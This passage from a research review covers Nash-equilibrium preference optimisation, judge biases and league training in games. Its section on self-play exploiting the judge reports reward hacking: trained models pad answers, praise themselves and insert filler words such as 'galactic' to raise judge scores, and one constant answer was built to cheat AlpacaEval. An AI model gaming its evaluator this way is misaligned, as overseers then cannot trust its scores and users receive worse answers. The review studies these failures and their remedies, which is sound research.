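| DNO, in theory | averaging | average | original | as SPO, if every round is exact |
| Nash-MD | penalty | last version | penalised | $1/T$ |
| INPO | penalty | last version | penalised | $1/T$ |
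| MPO | moving anchor | last version | original | geometric within a stage, none overall |
| ONPO | look-ahead | average | original | $1/T$ |
| EGPO | look-ahead and penalty | last version | penalised | geometric |
| EGPO, tiny penalty | look-ahead | last version | original | $1/T$ |
| Self-play gradient | strong penalty | last version | penalised | geometric with exact gradients |
| Nash Prox, in theory | proximal step | last version | penalised | converges with high probability |

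Zhou and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model with six of these algorithms and implementations, using another small model as the judge. The best EGPO version beat the reference policy 77 percent of the time. Nash-MD and the ordinary penalised update each beat it 73 percent of the time, and MPO 72 percent. A different implementation of Nash-MD reached only 55 percent, so implementation mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

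They describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but beat the reference by a slightly smaller margin than Nash-MD did. The margins are inconsistent, but there is no cycle, since the judge preferred MPO to both. Their head-to-head results put all six methods in a single order, with EGPO at the top.

### What the proofs assume

Most of the proofs assume that every round reaches its exact optimum. Real runs seldom do, and the errors can build up. EGPO's analysis allows for noise in the win rates, which leaves some error that further training cannot remove. With 100 comparisons per win rate, 1,000 possible answers and $\tau = 0.1$, the guaranteed limit on the KL divergence from the equilibrium is about 0.8. At $\tau = 0.01$ it is about 8, which is too loose to be useful.

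The proofs also assume that the policy class contains the result of every update. This always holds for a table of separate probabilities, but it may not hold for a neural network, because its parameters are shared. Even the analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues assumes that the gradient becomes small only when the policy is close to its best response. They verify this for simple policies and some wider classes, but it is not known to hold for a large language model.

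Most analyses also assume that the preference function is known, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* points out. Hosseini and colleagues bound the effect of the judge's errors when a method only sees answers sampled from the reference policy. If the judge's typical error on those answers is $\varepsilon$ and the rarest possible answer has probability $1/C$, the sampled equilibrium's duality gap, which is twice its exploitability, is at most $3\varepsilon C$. When the rarest answer has a probability of 0.1 percent, the bound is informative only if the judge's error is below about 0.03 percentage points. They also prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still badly misjudge the rare one that would beat them.

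*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows how such a rare answer can make on-policy training fail. It constructs a game in which INPO almost never samples the answers it needs to learn about, and the number of comparisons required grows exponentially with $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.01$, INPO could use about 900 million comparisons and still, with 95 percent probability, never get close to the equilibrium. At $\tau = 0.1$, the result gives no meaningful lower bound on the number of comparisons, so the problem is greatest with the weak penalties that bring the two equilibria closest together.

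The proposed remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy to find opponents whose results are still uncertain, and adds their answers to the comparisons. In theory, this removes the exponential growth. A simplified version for language models outperformed the competing methods on several benchmarks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. More varied training data could produce the same improvement, whether or not any preferences were cyclic.

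### Is the equilibrium worth reaching?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Back to Blackwell* that voting theorists have studied this equilibrium since the 1960s under the name "maximal lottery". The candidates are the answers, the voters are the people whose preferences the judge pools, and the lottery is the equilibrium mixture.

Swamy and colleagues highlight a property called consistency. If a lottery is an equilibrium for each of two groups of voters, it is also an equilibrium for the combined group. The combined win rates are averages of the two groups' win rates, so an opponent that cannot beat the lottery in either group cannot beat it in the combined group. A developer can therefore merge two sets of preference data that share an equilibrium without losing it.

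When one answer beats every other, the Nash equilibrium always gives that answer, but a fitted score may not rank it first. Suppose the judge prefers X to Y 51 percent of the time, X to Z 51 percent of the time, and Y to Z 99 percent of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their average win rates, which are 51 percent for X, 74 percent for Y and 25 percent for Z. The fit therefore ranks Y first, while the equilibrium gives X every time.

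Whether X is the better choice is debatable, because nearly everyone prefers Y to Z, while opinion is divided when X is compared with either. The equilibrium follows the narrow majority and ignores how large the majorities are. Swamy and colleagues object to reward models because, when two answers each appeal to half the population, a small estimation error can make the policy choose one of them every time. The equilibrium without a penalty also chooses one answer every time if the estimated preference for it is 50.1 percent. The stability that Munos and colleagues found in their three-group example depends on the cycle. With only two answers, the policy changes gradually as the preference crosses 50 percent only if there is a penalty. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, a 51 percent preference produces a policy that gives the favourite 52 percent of the time at $\tau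 = 0.1$ and 73 percent at $\tau = 0.01$.

An equilibrium can be criticised for depending on which answers are compared. Removing C from the three-answer cycle, for example, changes the equilibrium from an even mix to always answering B. But a fitted score can depend on even less relevant answers. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z loses to both of the others, yet leaving it out of the data changes the highest-scoring answer from Y to X. The equilibrium is X either way. Munos and colleagues also point out that a fitted score changes with the mix of answers in the data, whereas the probability that people prefer one particular answer to another does not. A developer can therefore keep old comparisons when the model changes, although a judge trained on limited data will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

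A third complaint is that the equilibrium requires a model to answer at random. Language models already do this, and the equilibrium requires it only when every answer loses to some other answer. The user still receives only one answer, though, and most people may prefer another answer to it. The opponent in the definition represents any other policy the developer could have chosen, rather than the user, who does not normally play against the model. The equilibrium ensures that the judge would not prefer any such policy on average. But if a question has a correct answer, a mixture of answers is a sign that the judge is unreliable, and improving the judge would help more than improving the equilibrium.

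### Judges that can represent a cycle

An equilibrium method can respond only to cycles that its judge can represent. A judge that processes two answers together can represent any cycle, but comparing $K$ answers takes on the order of $K^2$ evaluations. The General Preference Model processes each answer once and turns it into a list of numbers. In the simplest case, the list is a point on a circle, and the score of one answer against another is the sine of the angle between them. Three answers placed 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which corresponds to winning 70 percent of the time.

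The circle has no room for a fourth answer that beats all three. It would have to be less than 180 degrees ahead of each of them, and three evenly spaced points do not fit in a half-circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists help, but that for any fixed length some cycle leaves no place for an answer that beats all its members. Its remedy is to add an ordinary reward $r$ to the circular part:

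$$s(y, y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y').$$

Here $v(y)$ is the list for answer $y$, and the matrix $W$ makes the second part change sign when the answers swap places. A fourth answer can now win through a high reward, whatever its position on the circle. Training starts with the reward and gradually adds the cyclic part.

On artificial data that mixed rankings with cycles, this hybrid judge learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it improved results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, by 1.23 percentage points. A policy trained with it reached a length-controlled win rate of up to 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval and scored 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard, well above the results of policies trained by SPPO with either of the older kinds of judge.

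Zhang and colleagues deal with cycles that come from combining several criteria. They have the judge give a separate verdict on each criterion, which they find reduces cycles but doesn't eliminate them. They then seek a Blackwell winner, a policy that does well on every criterion against every opponent.

With several criteria, von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer holds, so it matters which player moves first. In the example of accuracy, clarity and brevity, each of the three answers is best on a different criterion. An opponent who sees the model's policy can choose both an answer and the criterion used to judge it. If the model mixes the three answers evenly, the opponent can always give A and choose accuracy. The model then gives A a third of the time and wins half of those ties, so it wins one time in six. No other policy can guarantee more. If the opponent had to choose first, the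 model could copy its answer and win half the time on any criterion.

Every policy looks bad against an opponent this powerful. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the opponent for moving away from the reference policy, which also gives an exact formula for the opponent's best reply. For each prompt, their algorithm, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the model is currently weakest and trains on it. In tests with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, PROSPER did better at instruction following and general chat than the other methods they tried.

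### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

The benchmark results give little reason to think so. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a judge can pick the right answer from several, and a single score could in principle get every such question right. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* highlights its results on questions with several acceptable answers, but ties are not cycles, and a score can represent a tie by giving two answers the same number. AlpacaEval uses a fixed baseline, so a policy may do well on it even if some other opponent could easily beat that policy. The policies that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares also differ in both the judge and the training schedule.

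Cycles are also rare, which limits the possible benefit. The best ranking of a cyclic triple still gets two of the three comparisons right. The highest rate of full cycles that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo was about 3 percent of triples. At that rate, a judge that represents cycles perfectly would correctly predict at most one more comparison in a hundred than the best ranking of each triple.

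PROSPER's improvement could have at least two other causes. Separate criteria give the model more detailed feedback, and training on its weakest criterion focuses on where it can improve most. Both would help even if every criterion ranked the answers perfectly.

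## Does self-play learn to exploit the judge?

A model trained by self-play can learn to exploit the judge whenever the judge consistently rewards something other than quality and the model can produce it. Seeking the Nash equilibrium does not prevent this, because the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones, define the equilibrium. In experiments where researchers deliberately planted biases in the judge, models learned to exploit them. The evidence from ordinary self-play is weaker, partly because researchers often train and test a model with the same judge.

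### How a bias becomes the equilibrium

Suppose a model can answer a question concisely or pad the same answer to twice the length. Padding the answer lowers its quality by half a point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so people prefer the concise answer 62 percent of the time. The judge scores quality correctly but adds one point for the extra length. The padded answer therefore leads by half a point and wins 62 percent of the judge's comparisons.

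The padded answer is now the Nash equilibrium, since no other answer beats it. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and ends up always padding, the judge prefers the final version to the first 56 percent of the time, but people prefer it 44 percent of the time.

The preferences in this example are transitive. If doubling the length again takes away another half point and adds another point, the longest answer beats the padded one 62 percent of the time and the concise one 73 percent. Training therefore produces longer and longer answers until they reach a length limit, and using a judge that can represent cycles would not change this.

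The effect of the bias depends on its size relative to the difference in quality. With a bonus of 0.4 points, the concise answer would still win 52 percent of the time and would remain the equilibrium. But the answers that self-play compares are often close in quality, so even a small bias can change which one wins. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduces this effect. With the full one-point bonus, a penalty weight of $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the model pads 77 percent of the time instead of always.

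### Judges with known faults

With a real judge, it is hard to know whether a rising score means better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known flaw to the reward. One model judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge added half a point if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. The model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on the sum, while the researchers tracked the two scores separately. The judges scored answers one at a time, but the answers still competed because training favoured those that scored higher than the model's other answers to the same prompt.

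In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The model never exploited the bonus for blessings on instruction-following tasks or the bonus for formatting on health questions, perhaps because it rarely produced those features there.

Exploitation began sooner when the feature the judge favoured tended to accompany good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, it began around step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and around step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. A short run can therefore end before a bias has any visible effect.

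Other tests did not always reveal the damage. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to some of the same patterns.

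The same divergence appears with judges that nobody has tampered with. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two reward models, one fitted to psychologists' preferences between counselling replies and the other to readers' preferences between short stories. Both reward scores rose throughout training, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for the counselling model and from 58.9 to 54.8 for the story model. By the end, about 60 percent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

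### Three rounds with GPT-4o in every role

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, published in November 2026 by a team at the software company Synopsys, has the most detailed recent test of an equilibrium-seeking method. The team re-implemented the practical, DPO-like version of DNO and ran it in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

They split about 64,000 prompts into three sets, one for each round. For each prompt, the current model wrote five answers and GPT-4o wrote one. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. A training pair needed a winner rated at least 5 and a loser at least two points below it, or one point below if the model's answer beat GPT-4o's.

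The team compared each version's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with answers from GPT-4o and an older model, GPT-4-0613. GPT-4o judged both comparisons. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
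| Llama, before training | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Llama, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| Llama, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| Llama, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral, before training | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Mistral, round 1 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| Mistral, round 3 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

The gains are large, and the trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. But GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, served as an opponent and judged the test. Its answers won 23 to 67 percent of the training pairs, depending on the model and round. The models may have learned to answer better, to answer more like GPT-4o, or both, and a test judged by GPT-4o cannot show which.

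The growth in length is also consistent with exploitation, because the ratings did not correct for length, but it does not prove it, since longer answers can contain more useful information. The mean overstates the change in Llama's typical answer. In the last round, the median was 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below the mean, and about 5 percent of answers reached or nearly reached the output length limit.

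The length adjustment does not settle whether the models learned to exploit the judge. Mistral's final win rate against GPT-4o was 18.5 percent before the adjustment and 18.4 percent after it, even though its answers had become more than five times as long. Either GPT-4o barely rewarded the extra length, or the adjustment does not work for answers this long. The team did not check the second possibility. In a separate set of runs with Llama, removing GPT-4o's answers from training lowered the adjusted win rate against GPT-4-0613 from 69 to 55 percent but raised the unadjusted rate from 64 to 66 percent, so those answers appear to have helped only if the adjustment is reliable.

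Mistral's win rate against GPT-4o kept rising, but its win rate against the older opponent stopped improving after the second round. The team suggests that Mistral's answers may have been becoming more like GPT-4o's, and that the judge may treat this resemblance differently when GPT-4o is the opponent. However, the fall against the older opponent was half a point, or 2.3 points without the length adjustment, which is small enough to be chance.

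Changing the rater partly tests whether the gains depend on GPT-4o's ratings. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead, the Llama model reached 40.1 percent against GPT-4o and kept 62 percent of the gain. With Mistral Large as the rater, the Mistral model reached 16.3 percent and kept 82 percent of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore does not require GPT-4o's ratings. But GPT-4o still judged the test, and the team did not record which model wrote the extra training answers in these runs. The Mistral model's answers also grew to 7,699 characters, so the growth in length was not specific to GPT-4o's ratings.

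The team ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They regard differences of a few points as suggestive, and say that part of the gain may come from GPT-4o rating answers like its own more highly. They say the most important missing tests include using a judge from outside the GPT family and comparing answers of equal length.

Other methods also lengthen answers. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three rounds of IPO took a Mistral model's answers from 1,676 to 2,760 characters. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 17 to 24 percent in the first round. The later rounds made the answers longer still, but the length-controlled rate fell to 20 percent, while the unadjusted rate ended slightly above its first-round level.

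### What judges reward besides quality

The best-documented bias in judges is a preference for longer answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, particularly length, as the most common way for models to raise their scores without improving. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares twelve model judges with people and finds that, on most criteria, most of the judges favoured the longer answer more than people did.

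Even small differences in length can affect which response wins. When Zarei and colleagues let models write news summaries without enforcing a length, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they held each summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57 percent.

Judges may also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. Naming the models reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so the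 judges probably respond to style or reasoning habits rather than to a label. Longer answers ranked higher here too, with a doubling in length associated with a gain of 1.3 places.

Some apparent self-preference is uncertainty, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own inferior answers 38 percent of the time, only 5 percentage points more often than it favoured the replacements. Across four earlier experiments that they repeated, about half of the findings were no longer statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also finds that much self-preference is deserved, and that the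 harmful kind persists mainly on problems that the judge solves badly.

Uncertainty cannot explain all of the medical result. A judge that ranked answers at random would move weak answers up and strong ones down. That might explain the results for the two Qwen models, whose answers usually ranked near the bottom. But Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers about one place higher than the other judges did, even though they already ranked first on average. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so they cannot yet tell which judges are more accurate.

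For self-play, a more relevant question is whether a judge favours models that have learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those larger models judge the results. They measured the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average that two judges gave that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges and Mistral models as their students, the excess was 23.6 percent. If that average were 50 percent, a judge would give its own student a win rate of about 62 percent, and the other judge would give the same student about 38 percent.

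The excess fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was a different model from the same series as the one that wrote the training answers, and to 2.8 percent when the judge came from an older series by the same company. The excess also depended on how the student learned. Copying answers produced the full 23.6 percent, but DPO on the judge's verdicts produced only 5.2 percent. Standard self-play resembles the DPO case. The DNO runs fall between the two, because many of the winning answers came from GPT-4o itself.

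The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style or formatting roughly halved the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini. Hiding which model wrote an answer is therefore not enough to eliminate the excess.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme failure. A "model" that gives the same meaningless answer to every question reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified entry at the time had 57.5 percent. Adjusting for length raised its win rate from 76.9 percent because the answer was short, which shows that correcting one bias can make another easier to exploit.

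The judge was a 2023 GPT-4 model, and the researchers designed the answer to deceive it. Ordinary self-play is unlikely to find such an answer, because the model being trained would almost never produce it. But the case is a real example of the problem Hosseini and colleagues describe, in which a generally accurate judge badly misjudges a rare answer.

### When the model judges itself

Some developers use the model under training as its own judge, so the judge changes along with the policy. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Putting this reward into the usual update gives

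$$\pi_{t+1,i} \;\propto\; \pi_{t,i}\,e^{\beta \ln \pi_{t,i}} = \pi_{t,i}^{\,1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent will give the first answer 69, 84 and then 96 percent of the time over the next three rounds, whether or not that answer is correct.

Fu and colleagues prove that repeated rounds make the model more consistent and that the effect of a poor start fades exponentially. But they define success as putting more than half the probability on the model's own favourite answer, and the reward includes no outside measure of quality. Their result helps explain why such training can be stable, and the training can improve a model whose favourite answers are usually right.

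Developers often ask the model to grade its own answers, and this grading may draw on knowledge that the answers do not show. Chen, Zhu and colleagues include a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way in the results they compile. Over its three versions, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10 to 20 percent and its answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters.

### Remedies and their limits

S-SPPO, the method of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, deals with judges that are too confident. They found that PairRM, the small judge that SPPO uses, often gives a decisive verdict between two answers that mean almost the same thing. Ordinary SPPO then trains the model to treat a trivial difference as an important one. S-SPPO measures the similarity $S$ of the two answers, from 0 to 1, and moves the win rate $\hat P$ used in training towards one half:

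$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\bigl(\hat P - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

If the judge gives an answer 95 percent and the similarity between the two answers is 0.9, the adjusted figure is 54.5 percent. The method also trains the model to keep its internal representations of the two answers apart.

Over three rounds with Llama-3-8B, plain SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 31.7 to 38.8 percent, but its scores fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. S-SPPO improved on all three, ending at 41.0 percent, 31.5 and 8.22. The declines under SPPO are small, so "collapse", the word Chen, Zhu and colleagues use for the Arena-Hard result, is too strong.

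Damping the judge's confident verdicts cannot remove a consistent bias. An answer that wins 54.5 percent of the time is still preferred, so training without a penalty still ends up producing it, but more slowly. S-SPPO's answers were also longer than SPPO's, at 2,287 characters compared with 2,066.

Using several judges helps if their biases differ. In the example of the padded answer, suppose we add two judges that do not favour length. Averaging the three judges' preferences gives the concise answer a 54 percent win rate and makes it the equilibrium again. If all three share the bias, averaging changes nothing. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels from different model families, because judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. But judges from different companies may still favour similar styles, which might explain why Li, Sun and colleagues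 found almost no excess between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. If so, adding one to the other would reveal little.

Another option is to correct the judge using human verdicts. Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often a GPT-4 judge wrongly favoured its students than wrongly rejected them. Calibrating the judge on separate examples cut that difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while warning the judge in its prompt did not help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that asking judges to reason first reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of this after accounting for uncertainty.

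A correction made before training can miss faults that appear only later. Baldo and colleagues have a separate model inspect 32 new answers every five training steps and describe any suspicious habit that the reward model seems to score highly. Another judge then subtracts half a point for each of these habits it finds in an answer. With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the final story score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent exploitation, and training with the evolving penalties still produced better results after the retraining.

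### Telling exploitation from circling

Each new version of a model can beat the previous one whether the model is cycling or exploiting its judge. Comparing the newest version with much older ones, using both the training judge and independent judges, can distinguish the two.

| | Training judge's verdict on the newest version | Independent judges' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | beats all older versions | beats older versions |
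| Circling | loses to some older versions | no lasting improvement |
| Exploitation | beats all older versions | ties with or loses to older versions |

The training judge's preferences are enough to detect cycling, because the cycle is in those preferences, but they are not enough to detect exploitation. In the padding example, the judge prefers the longest answer to the original 73 percent of the time, while people prefer the original 73 percent of the time.

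An independent judge can mistake exploitation for progress if it shares the training judge's bias. Arena-Hard, for example, gave a higher score to the model that had learned to praise itself. A drop in the independent judge's score can also come from noise or forgetting rather than exploitation. The evidence for exploitation is more convincing if researchers can identify a habit that spreads as the two judges' scores diverge, such as starting replies with "Okay", and show that removing it restores the independent judge's score.

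A model may pad every answer while cycling through different styles. The training judge's preferences between versions of the model can reveal the cycle, but only independent judges can show that all the versions are too long.

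## What did league training in StarCraft and other games show?

League training in the video game StarCraft II produced agents that beat nearly all human players. In a smaller experiment, an agent that practised only against its latest version was almost as strong on average as one that also faced older versions, but it usually had at least one predecessor it could no longer beat. A pool of old opponents could protect a language model from the same kind of forgetting, but it would not correct a biased judge.

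### Practising against the past

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent trains only against its newest version. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that if strategies form a cycle, the agent can improve against that version while getting worse against others. It loses its defence against an old strategy because it no longer faces that strategy in training.

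Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, keeps the old opponents and makes each new player the best reply to an even mixture of all earlier ones. In the uneven cycle from the section on populations, B beats A 90 percent of the time, A beats C 70 percent of the time and C beats B 60 percent of the time. The equilibrium is 14 percent A, 29 percent B and 57 percent C. An agent that only learns to beat its latest version goes from A to B to C and back to A. Even a mixture of all its versions, with a third of each, loses to B 60 percent of the time. Under fictitious play, the first 56 players can be 5 of A, 16 of B and 35 of C, and the best opponent beats that mixture only 51 percent of the time. The newest player is still easy to beat, because it always plays a single strategy. Only the mixture approaches the equilibrium, and *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that this can be very slow in games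 with many strategies.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that makes the mixture of opponents adjustable. PSRO keeps a pool of agents and a table of their results against one another. In each round, a chosen rule turns the table into a mixture of opponents, and reinforcement learning trains a new agent against that mixture. The new agent joins the pool, and further games fill in its row of the table.

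The kind of training depends on the rule for weighting the agents. If all the weight goes to the latest agent, PSRO becomes the simple method that cycles. Equal weights give fictitious play. A third rule, double oracle, takes its weights from the equilibrium of the table. In the uneven cycle, it needs only three agents. It starts with A, finds B and then C, and the table of all three gives the exact equilibrium. In the worst case, though, double oracle has to find every strategy in the game. Its agents also get no practice in situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so Lanctot and colleagues give every agent in the pool a minimum chance of selection.

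### How AlphaStar's league worked

DeepMind built its StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, around a more elaborate pool called a league (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Each plays one of three races, which have different units.

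Every agent started as a network trained to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained together for 44 days. The system regularly saved frozen copies of them as permanent opponents, and by the end it had created almost 900. There were three types of agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, learn to beat everyone. They play 35 percent of their games against the current main agents and 50 percent against all the frozen players. The other 15 percent are against past main exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat. If there are none, these games go to self-play.
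- **Main exploiters**, one for each race, train against the current main agents to expose their weaknesses. An exploiter that wins less than 20 percent of the time plays half its games against older, easier copies. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70 percent of the time, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets it to the imitation network.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, train against all the frozen players to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat. After saving a copy, the system resets them a quarter of the time.

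AlphaStar chooses each frozen opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against that opponent and $p$ sets how strongly this favours hard opponents. With $p=1$, three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time get 7, 36 and 57 percent of the games. This pushes the agent to improve its worst results, whereas choosing opponents evenly would waste many games on players it always beats and could leave it vulnerable to a rare strategy. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of similar strength and gives the same three opponents 18, 50 and 32 percent of the games.

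### Results against people and past versions

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final agents won 61 of 90 games. With all three races, their ratings placed them in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. The networks trained only by imitation had ranked above 84 percent of players. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test does not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

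The AlphaStar team ran shorter experiments with one map, one race and no exploiters to see what the choice of opponents contributed. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. They also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
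| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

Elo ratings and win rates against past versions reveal different problems. The last two agents are only 21 Elo points apart, which is close to an even match, but the one that played only its latest version did much worse against its most difficult predecessor. The agent trained by fictitious play forgot little but was nearly 400 points weaker, probably because it played so many games against opponents it had already mastered. A high win rate against past versions therefore doesn't prove that an agent is strong, since those versions may all be weak.

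Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A third measure, relative population performance, compares whole leagues when each plays its equilibrium mixture. It rose from 6 percent to 35 percent with main exploiters, and to 62 percent with both kinds. Some of that increase may come from the exploiters' own contribution to the mixture, so the ratings are better evidence that the main agents improved.

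Human data mattered even more. Without it, training reached a rating of only 149. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1,020, and adding a penalty for moving away from that network raised it to 1,400. The penalty, which works like the one for moving away from the reference policy in preference training, added 380 points, while the two kinds of exploiter together added 284. AlphaStar's success is therefore not evidence that a league would work without a good starting point and a penalty of this kind.

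During the full 44-day run, the equilibrium mixture of all saved players consisted mostly of recent ones. For example, one player entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. If the league had been cycling, old players should have kept returning to the mixture.

### Why a population has to cover the game

Balduzzi and colleagues explain why a single agent may not be enough. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a score, and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' scores. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents cancel its losses against others, so no agent is better than another on average.

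"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" represents each agent by its list of results against the rest of the population. The lists are points in space, and the shape that encloses them contains every mixture of the agents. A duplicate agent leaves the shape unchanged, while an agent with a new pattern of wins and losses can enlarge it. If one population's mixtures include all of another's, the first does at least as well against any opposing population. Training then aims to enlarge the shape, since there may be no best agent.

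A cycle can also go undetected if the population lacks one of its strategies. Suppose B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If the population contains only A and B, B looks like the best strategy, and the results contain no evidence of C. Finding C requires further search.

Training against the equilibrium mixture stops helping once the population contains the equilibrium of the whole game, because nothing beats that mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train each agent in the mixture against the opponents it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, this turns an unreliable "rock" into one that beats scissors more consistently. Training it against paper would make it more like scissors and the population less varied. AlphaStar's main agents instead concentrate on opponents that beat them, since each is meant to have no weaknesses, and the exploiters supply the variety.

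They tested the idea on two games, including Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Their method did best in both games, and the final agent from ordinary self-play did worst. But when they kept all the self-play agents, that population slightly outperformed fictitious play and double oracle at Blotto, though it remained last in the other game. Saving the old versions can therefore provide much of the benefit, even if the agent never trains against them.

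### Games shaped like spinning tops

How large a population needs to be depends on the skill levels at which strategies cycle. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy have many cycles among middling strategies and few among the worst or the best. A plot of such a game, with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, is shaped like a spinning top.

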